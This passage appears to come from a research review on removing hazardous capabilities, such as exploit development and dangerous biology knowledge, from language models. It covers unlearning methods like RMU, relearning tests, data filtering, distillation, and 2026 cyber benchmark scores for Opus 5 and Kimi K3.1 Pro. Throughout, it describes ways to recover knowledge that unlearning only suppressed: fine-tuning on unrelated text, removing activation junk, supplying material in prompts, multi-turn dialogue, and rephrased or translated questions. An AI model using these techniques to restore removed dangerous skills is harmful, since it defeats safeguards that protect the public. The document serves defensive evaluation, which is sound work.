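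Only unblocking is purely a failure of localization, since the developer changed something that controls the skill instead of the parts that perform it. Relearning with little training can also happen because the search missed some of the specialist parts, but keeping the general skills makes a composite skill easy to relearn too, and rebuilding would work even after a perfect edit.

Composite skills are the most vulnerable to rebuilding because the prompt has to supply so little. To recover a phone number removed from the model, a user would have to put the number itself in the prompt, which would be pointless. In the hand-designed parity network, the deleted neurons only combined four answers. If a language model could still work out those four answers, a user could explain in one sentence how to combine them.

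### Reading a recovery curve

Researchers can plot the results of a relearning test as a curve of the skill's score against the amount of retraining. If the score rises after retraining on unrelated text, the skill was still in the network but blocked. If it rises after retraining on examples of the skill, the model could also have learned the skill again. The retraining budget, meaning the number of examples and training steps, represents an attacker's resources.

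A recovery time by itself doesn't show whether the information was hidden or gone, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, so the curve also needs to be compared with a filtered model's. The invented scores below give the percentage of exploit tasks that the two models solve as they retrain on the same examples. The original model solved 60 percent.

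| Steps of retraining | Edited model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 16 | 5 |
| 100 | 33 | 9 |
| 500 | 45 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 51 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 52 |

Before retraining, the edited and filtered models are equally bad at the skill, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them. During retraining, the edited model reaches 33 percent in 100 steps, while the filtered model needs 2,000, because the edit left some of the skill behind. By 10,000 steps the gap has shrunk to 4 points because both models have had time to learn the skill. A researcher who looked only at the end might conclude that the edit had worked almost as well as filtering.

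The filtered model's curve shows how quickly a model with the general skills, but no experience of exploits, can learn to develop them. If that curve were steep, even perfect removal would give little protection against someone who can retrain the model.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, retrain each model at several learning rates and record the strongest recovery, since an attacker could try several too. They reduce the comparison to one number:

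robustness = (score after plain unlearning − score after the new method) ÷ (score after plain unlearning − score of the filtered model)

All three scores come from retrained models. In the invented example, another edited model that scored 15 percent after 100 steps would have a robustness of (33 − 15) ÷ (33 − 9) = 0.75. A value of 1 means that the edited model resists retraining as well as the filtered model does.

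### WMDP and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Much of the research on hazardous knowledge uses the benchmark and unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts and cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts asked about its precursors, neighbors and components. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack and focus mostly on finding flaws and preparing exploits.

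WMDP measures knowledge, and Li, Pan and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. A low score is also inconclusive for a composite skill, because the model may be able to work out some of what it doesn't remember.

Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains the model to minimize

loss = ‖*h*(forget text) − *c u*‖² + α‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖²

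averaged over tokens. Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's activation there, *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text toward a long, meaningless vector that later layers can't easily use. The second protects ordinary text. RMU updates weights in only three layers.

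The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 and 31.2 | 44.0 and 28.2 | 58.1 and 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 and 30.7 | 49.7 and 29.0 | 72.6 and 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 and 34.0 | 52.0 and 30.8 | 68.2 and 67.1 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score only slightly, but it severely damaged performance on the subjects closest to the forget set. Zephyr kept its scores on college biology and college computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security fell sharply, although those questions cover introductory, harmless material. The retain text came from Wikipedia, which gave RMU little information about which biology and security knowledge to keep. Li, Pan and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and security texts for this purpose, but RMU worked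 better with dissimilar text, because the texts that would best protect computer security were also the most likely to teach the forgotten knowledge again.

Early tests suggested that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes on the models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts overcame the original Yi model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. However, this search covered only one question from each field. Li, Pan and colleagues also suspected that a method confined to three layers might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

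Later work supports that suspicion. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a forum post, reports that RMU mostly works by adding junk to the residual stream on hazardous text. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project on versions of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning an RMU model on grade-school math problems raised its WMDP biology score from 28.1 to 69.5 percent, close to the original model's 73.2. Math problems can't teach virology, and the MMLU score fell slightly, so the rise comes from unblocking knowledge the model still had, not from new learning or a general improvement.

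The same project tested whether the block was a form of refusal. In a variant of RMU, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 98 percent to zero but did not restore any biology knowledge. The project also found that multiple-choice scores exaggerate recovery. After ablating a different direction derived from hazardous text, the RMU model answered more questions correctly, but in a small sample of the newly correct answers, only 40 percent came with reasoning that supported them.

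Better localization may make RMU more robust. Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, find the attention heads most sensitive to hazardous text and perturb them during unlearning, so that the unlearning has to withstand small changes to those heads. After retraining on ten forget examples, a Zephyr model treated with ordinary RMU answered 48.4 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 64.6 percent for the original model. The new method resisted retraining better in tests with up to 50 examples. Because 50 examples is very little retraining data, it remains unclear how the method compares with filtering against a more determined attacker.

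### Recovering facts from other facts

Retraining on the forget set has an obvious weakness as a test, because the model may simply learn the answers again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After a model unlearns all of them, they retrain it on four-fifths (628 questions) and test it on the remaining 157. Since the retraining can't teach the tested facts, any that return must have been in the weights. The researchers calculate

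recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The researchers tested RMU, gradient ascent balanced by training on retain data, and training on wrong answers, mainly in Llama 3 8B. For facts from pretraining, all three methods had recovery rates of at least 88 percent when unlearning reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5 percent. Guessing accounts for part of these rates. If the original model scores 70 percent on questions with four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25 percent and has a recovery rate of 36 percent, which is still far below 88. Stronger unlearning didn't help much, since facts often returned even when the researchers made no attempt to protect other knowledge.

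By contrast, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent for invented people's birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. Localization experiments that add facts to an already trained model may therefore make removal look easier than it is for knowledge learned in pretraining.

The test can still miss hidden knowledge if an edit hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because exposing some facts might not expose the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide particular people's birthdays while revealing others. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 percent, so the test detected the hidden knowledge even in this case.

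They say that their test doesn't extend to capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to find examples of a skill that teach nothing about one another. Training on exploits for one kind of flaw also gives a model practice in debugging and planning, which helps with other kinds. Researchers could correct for this by using a filtered model for comparison. They would retrain the edited and filtered models on some kinds of exploit, test both on other kinds, and attribute only the edited model's extra improvement over the filtered model to what the edit left behind.

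### How long filtered models resist retraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured how much protection filtering provides. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to hazardous biology. One filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, another filter passed such documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute and did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities.

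The researchers then retrained the models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly undid one of those defenses, circuit breaking, which trains a model to redirect its activations on harmful text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had no suppressed knowledge to recover. Models trained with Selective Gradient Masking or with Roland and colleagues' GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtered models in each method's own experiments.

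Multiple-choice tests needed correction here too, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance before retraining.

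O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be good training data, which experts have to collect and check. This may be less of an obstacle for exploit development, because a program can check whether an exploit works.

The experiments also tested knowledge rather than skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents and fails for dispositions such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. A composite skill falls between the two. Filtering may keep a model from learning an unusual technique for defeating a defense, but the reasoning that applies the technique comes from all the code the model has read.

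### Copying only the wanted behavior

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues began by using it to show that a model's outputs are weak evidence that a skill has been removed. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

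Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly, but it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that began with random weights and imitated the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to removing a composite skill, because a person can multiply by repeated addition. A small network may multiply another way, however.

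Developers don't normally have a perfectly filtered teacher, so Lee, Foote and colleagues instead used a model treated with ordinary unlearning. The student again relearned the skill much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases nearly as slowly as a filtered model. Mechanisms that the teacher has stopped using don't affect its outputs, so matching those outputs doesn't require the student to learn the unused mechanisms, and developers don't have to locate the skill in the teacher's network.

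Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the model keeps all its weights, including any that still support the removed skill. Larger values destroy more of the network, which makes the removal more robust, but repairing the model then takes more compute. At the strongest settings, the method matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute and labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

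Results on WMDP were weaker. The method slowed relearning in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, but its MMLU score was 4.88 percent lower, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute this to a very short repair that used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

Distillation also preserves the teacher's mistakes. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU scored 62 percent on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 percent for MaxEnt. The RMU model's student was also less robust than the MaxEnt model's. If unlearning exploit development made a teacher worse at debugging, the student would learn the impaired debugging.

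### Supplying the missing part in a prompt

Distillation and filtering protect against unblocking and make relearning slower, but they don't prevent rebuilding. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that recognizes animals by their features. The model classifies anything with the right ears, eyes and tail as a cat, a big striped cat as a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops as a zebra. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognize zebras, so a user can restore the concept by defining a tiger in a sentence. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this but also damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

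A model that had never been trained on text about tigers could use the same definition, so no unlearning method can solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter prompts and answers. Their argument is conceptual, but O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple case. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining the models and also giving them the abstract.

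Finding an answer in an abstract is easier than applying a technique to an unfamiliar program. *CL-bench (2026)*, a benchmark for learning from supplied material, describes the harder ability as combining new knowledge with the model's own reasoning. In early 2026, it called models' weakness at this a bottleneck. Any protection that comes from this weakness will shrink as models improve.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the user already has the information, since people can use search tools without one. This objection is persuasive for facts but less so for composite skills, because the model can also do the work that the information describes. A person with a manual on exploitation may lack the programming skill or time to follow it. The model's ability to use information it is given can also help defenders. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give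 trusted users' models access to a database of sensitive knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

A model can sometimes recover what it lost without help from a prompt. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models (2024)* used invented family relationships to test whether unlearning a fact also prevents a model from deducing it from other facts it has kept. Current methods could not prevent such deductions for even one fact while keeping the model useful.

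Conversation can also bring back unlearned knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction (2026)* found that many unlearning methods failed when the prompt included earlier dialogue or corrections. It tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. The dialogue may have rebuilt the knowledge by supplying information, or merely unblocked what the weights still held. Giving a filtered model the same dialogue would help distinguish the two. The cause is clearer in the studies reviewed by *Rethinking Benign Relearning (2026)*, where unlearned models leaked information when answering rephrased or translated questions. Rephrasing or translating a question doesn't add the missing information, so the models must have kept it.

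### What a claim of removal should pass

*Position* recommends testing whether a transferable capability survives, not only whether the model can reproduce the forget set, and comparing recovery with that of a retrained reference model. For a composite skill, the test needs the original model, the edited model and a model trained on filtered data, all given the same later training. The filter should remove specialist steps and keep ordinary debugging, even when both appear in one document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering (2026)* supports filtering within documents, because models can learn capabilities from short passages, and removing whole documents to catch them discards much harmless text.

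All three models should attempt complete, unfamiliar tasks that require the skill, tasks for each component skill, and harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty. The researchers would then repeat the tests after each of these treatments, using several learning rates and a range of budgets for those that involve training.

| Treatment | Likely explanation if the edited model gains more than the filtered one |
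|---|---|
| Training on unrelated, harmless tasks | The edit blocked the skill |
| Training on some forms of the skill, testing on others | Machinery common to several forms survived |
| Training on all forms of the skill | Leftover parts make relearning cheaper |
| Reference material in the prompt | The material reactivates knowledge that the edit left behind |
| Training and reference material together | Remnants survived that neither treatment exposes alone |

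Removal is supported if the edited model keeps its component skills and does no better than the filtered model at the target skill, both before and after every treatment. The claim that removal makes the model safe also requires that the filtered model stays well below the original at the target skill. If a filtered model with a manual in its prompt performs almost as well as the original, a developer can remove the skill completely and still release a model that can do the task.

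## Exploit development as a test case

None of the experiments so far has removed exploit development from a model that was good at it. But in 2026, three developers released strong coding models after trying to limit what the models learned about offensive security. The models' test scores indicate how much of the skill comes from the rest of their training, and so how much would remain after deleting a module that held only specialist knowledge.

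### From reducing the skill to not training it

Claude Opus 4.7 came first, in April. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the model's cyber capabilities, but its announcement doesn't explain the experiments or compare the model with a version trained normally. Opus 4.7 had weaker cyber capabilities than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, but it was also less capable in general, so it would probably have scored lower on cyber tasks anyway. Anthropic also automatically blocked high-risk cyber requests, so it evidently didn't rely on the experiments alone.

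In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic described a simpler approach for later models, which was to intentionally avoid training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. This is weaker than data filtering, because a model that is never trained on attack tasks can still learn about attacks from its pretraining text. Ordinary programming tasks also teach it to debug, use tools and recover from failed attempts.

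### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which has stronger cyber capabilities than either. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for the tests, so blocked requests don't explain any low scores. All the tests require the model to act, unlike WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and must find and exploit a flaw without hints about where to look. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser and allows 250 attempts at a working exploit. ExploitBench, the five-tier test of a browser's JavaScript engine, awards up to 16 "flags" for progress toward full control. CyScenarioBench requires a model to plan and carry out attacks with many dependent stages.

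| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox | Attempts with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox | Attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench | Average flags, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
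| CyScenarioBench | Challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. On OSS-Fuzz, it closed 99 percent of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in finding flaws but produced fewer than a third as many complete exploits as Mythos 5. On the Firefox test, it closed only 55 percent of the gap between those two models in working exploits.

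The Firefox test separates early and late stages of exploitation, because the models received the crashes at the start and the partial score rewards an early stage of the exploit. Anthropic instead interprets the results as another case of a model being good at finding vulnerabilities but weaker at exploiting them. Opus 5 made some progress in 218 attempts and finished 131 of them, or 60 percent, while Mythos 5 finished 221 of 225, or 98 percent. The pattern was similar on ExploitBench, where Opus 5 collected 94 percent as many flags as Mythos 5 but produced 75 percent as many complete exploits. In both tests, Opus 5 fell further behind toward the end of the task, which involves most of the specialist work of exploitation.

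General unreliability could produce the same pattern, because small errors compound. If a Firefox exploit took twenty equally difficult steps, the three models' scores would correspond to success rates of 89, 97 and 99.4 percent per step. Mythos 5 might then make fewer mistakes on any long task. Results on harmless work count against this explanation. A less reliable model should lag there too, but Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on three of six AI engineering tests, some of which Anthropic equates with up to 40 hours of human effort.

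The length of the task may still matter. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5: The System Card* that on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real software, Opus 5 did well with a two-hour limit but fell behind Mythos 5 with six hours. Mythos 5 may have more approaches to try when the first ones fail, or it may use a long session better.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a much smaller gap when it had an early version of Opus 5 attack simulated networks. Opus 5 completed the whole attack on one company network in 8 of 10 attempts, which is comparable to Mythos 5's result. On a better-defended network that no model has completed, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute builds its networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software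 and reused credentials, so attacking them probably takes less original exploit development than Anthropic's tests do. Withholding the specialist part of exploitation might therefore have almost no effect on other kinds of attack.

### What general training taught

Even without cyber training, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic believes general gains explain the rise. If so, the skill that Opus 4.8 appeared to lack depended more on general abilities than on practice at attacking software.

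This makes it hard to identify the specialist part from what a model currently fails to do. Someone who had tested only Opus 4.8 might have concluded that a model can't complete these exploits without specialist training. Mythos 5 also differs from Opus 5 in more than its security training, so its remaining advantage doesn't cleanly measure what that training adds. Another general improvement might close some of the gap.

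Anthropic still screens requests to Opus 5. One detector examines the model's activations for signs of harmful cyber use, and a separate language model helps determine which flagged conversations to block. At the ordinary access level, the system lets users look for flaws in source code but blocks exploit generation. This suppression separates finding flaws from exploiting them, on top of whatever separation the training produced. It works only while users must reach the model through services that apply the screening.

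### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, could not rely on such screening for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the model's weights. A developer has less control over access, monitoring and safeguards once the weights are widely distributed, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains. Moonshot therefore tried to limit what the model learned.

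As Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training, it noticed that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before training the version it released, but kept the general coding tasks.

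It then compared this version with one trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with defenses switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to produce a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the earlier Kimi K3 and for a rival open model. The last column of the table is inferred from the percentages.

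| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |

Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, but most of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained:

share of the gain that survived = (81.0 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 0.83

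Allowing three attempts makes this share look larger, because a model that often fails can still succeed on its second or third try. If all tasks were equally difficult and the attempts independent, the three Kimi models would succeed on 13, 42 and 54 percent of single attempts, and about 72 percent of the gain would have survived. This correction is rough because real tasks differ in difficulty.

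The size of the test matters more. The smallest test that could produce all four of Moonshot's percentages has 21 tasks, although a multiple such as 42 would also fit. With 21 tasks, the version of K3.1 Pro with the security data failed two and the version without it failed four. If removing the data had no effect and chance alone divided those six failures between the versions, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about a third of the time. (This calculation ignores that both versions faced the same tasks.) The removal may therefore have had no effect, or a larger one than the scores suggest. By contrast, even the version without the data completed ten more tasks than Kimi K3.

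Judging selectivity would also require ordinary coding scores with and without the security data. Without those scores, it is unclear whether the two missing tasks reflect a loss of specialist skill or slightly weaker programming.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, not to eliminate the skill. It judged K3.1 Pro to be behind the best closed models. A model can meet that standard and still solve four-fifths of the tasks.

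Maier calls Moonshot's comparison rare, and another open-weight release illustrates why it is valuable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Reflection whose training data excluded exploit collections, malware source code and similar material. Reflection also trained the model to refuse cyber requests. Beam performed about as well as comparable open models on 50 security challenges, but the report doesn't compare it with a version trained on the excluded material, so its scores don't measure the effect of the exclusion.

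### The limit on deleting a module

These results are evidence about training data, not about where any model stores the skill. Whether a skill was learned from general or specialist data doesn't determine whether it occupies a few dedicated neurons or is spread across the whole network. However, for methods that assign parameters by the label of the data, the source of a skill and its location are connected.

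Suppose Moonshot had routed the security data to a removable module instead of discarding it, then deleted the module after training. With perfect labels and no leakage, the remaining weights would have learned from the same data as the released model. The edited model should then solve about 17 of the 21 tasks, because it would still have everything the released model learned from general coding. If some of the security data had leaked into the remaining weights, the edited model might solve more.

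Deleting the module would reduce the score much further only if it also removed skills learned from the general data. That might happen if the module had come to hold skills that ordinary programming also requires, but then the model would lose ordinary coding ability too. This limit applies to any module defined by specialist data, including GRAM's cybersecurity module, which was trained on research papers.

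A search for components after training doesn't have the same limit. If the model had learned from ordinary coding how to combine its general skills into an exploit, and a few neurons performed that step, deleting them could remove more than filtering did. But the removal might not last. The later training that took Kimi from 7 tasks to 17 included no labeled security data, so a developer who deleted those neurons and then continued the same kind of training to improve the model's coding might unintentionally restore the skill.

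This also complicates the relearning tests, because harmless programming tasks may teach part of exploit development, whereas they can't teach virology. The comparison with a filtered model therefore matters even more here.

### What the filters may have left

One objection to the limit is that Moonshot's filter probably missed some material. The company found security content embedded in general data, and a discussion of a software flaw can appear in a bug report, a code comment or the description of a fix. Part of the released model's score may come from examples like these. A module could do better than a filter by absorbing some of the unlabeled material, as GRAM's modules appeared to do. But Roland and colleagues measured only text prediction, and absorption may work differently for a skill that a model learns by practicing tasks.

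Pretraining is a larger gap in the comparison, because Moonshot AI removed security data only from the later stages of training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The later stages may have taught the model to use knowledge it already had, in which case filtering security data out of the pretraining text, or routing it to a module from the start, could have removed considerably more.

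Kimi K3's low score doesn't rule this out. In an evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 was significantly worse at developing exploits than the strongest cyber-capable models. On average, it reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards allowed it to help with exploit development, so refusals probably don't explain the difference. But a model can have knowledge that it can't yet apply over a long task, so the score of 33.3 percent is only a minimum for what K3 had learned about exploitation.

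The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason for K3's weakness. US officials had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's models. Because Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, those outputs would have covered programming and agent tasks but contained few exploits. K3 could then have matched leading models on general tests without learning exploit development. If this is right, it supports the idea that developers can withhold the specialist part of a capability. However, K3.1 Pro gained ten tasks after Moonshot removed the security data it had identified, so withholding specialist examples may have delayed the skill until the model's general abilities improved.

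Opus 5 provides better evidence for a specialist part of exploit development. It matched or beat Mythos 5 on much harmless work and nearly matched it at finding flaws, but it produced working Firefox exploits in only 52 percent of attempts, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5. This 36-point gap is much larger than Moonshot's 9.5-point gap, but Moonshot varied part of the training data for one model, while Anthropic compared two models that may differ in many respects. Moonshot's hints and repeated attempts may also have made specialist knowledge less important.

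If the specialist part accounts for most of the Firefox gap, it could be worth deleting a module that held it. A model that finishes nearly every exploit it starts might then finish only three in five. That would be a real reduction, but the model would keep far more ability than most people would take "removed" to mean.

Training a model with security material filtered out of every stage, including pretraining, would show more clearly how much a module could achieve. Developers could compare that model with an unfiltered one on exploits and on equally long harmless programming tasks. They would need about 200 tasks for each model, more than in Moonshot's test, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90.5 to 81.0 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. ExploitGym, with nearly 900 vulnerabilities, is large enough.
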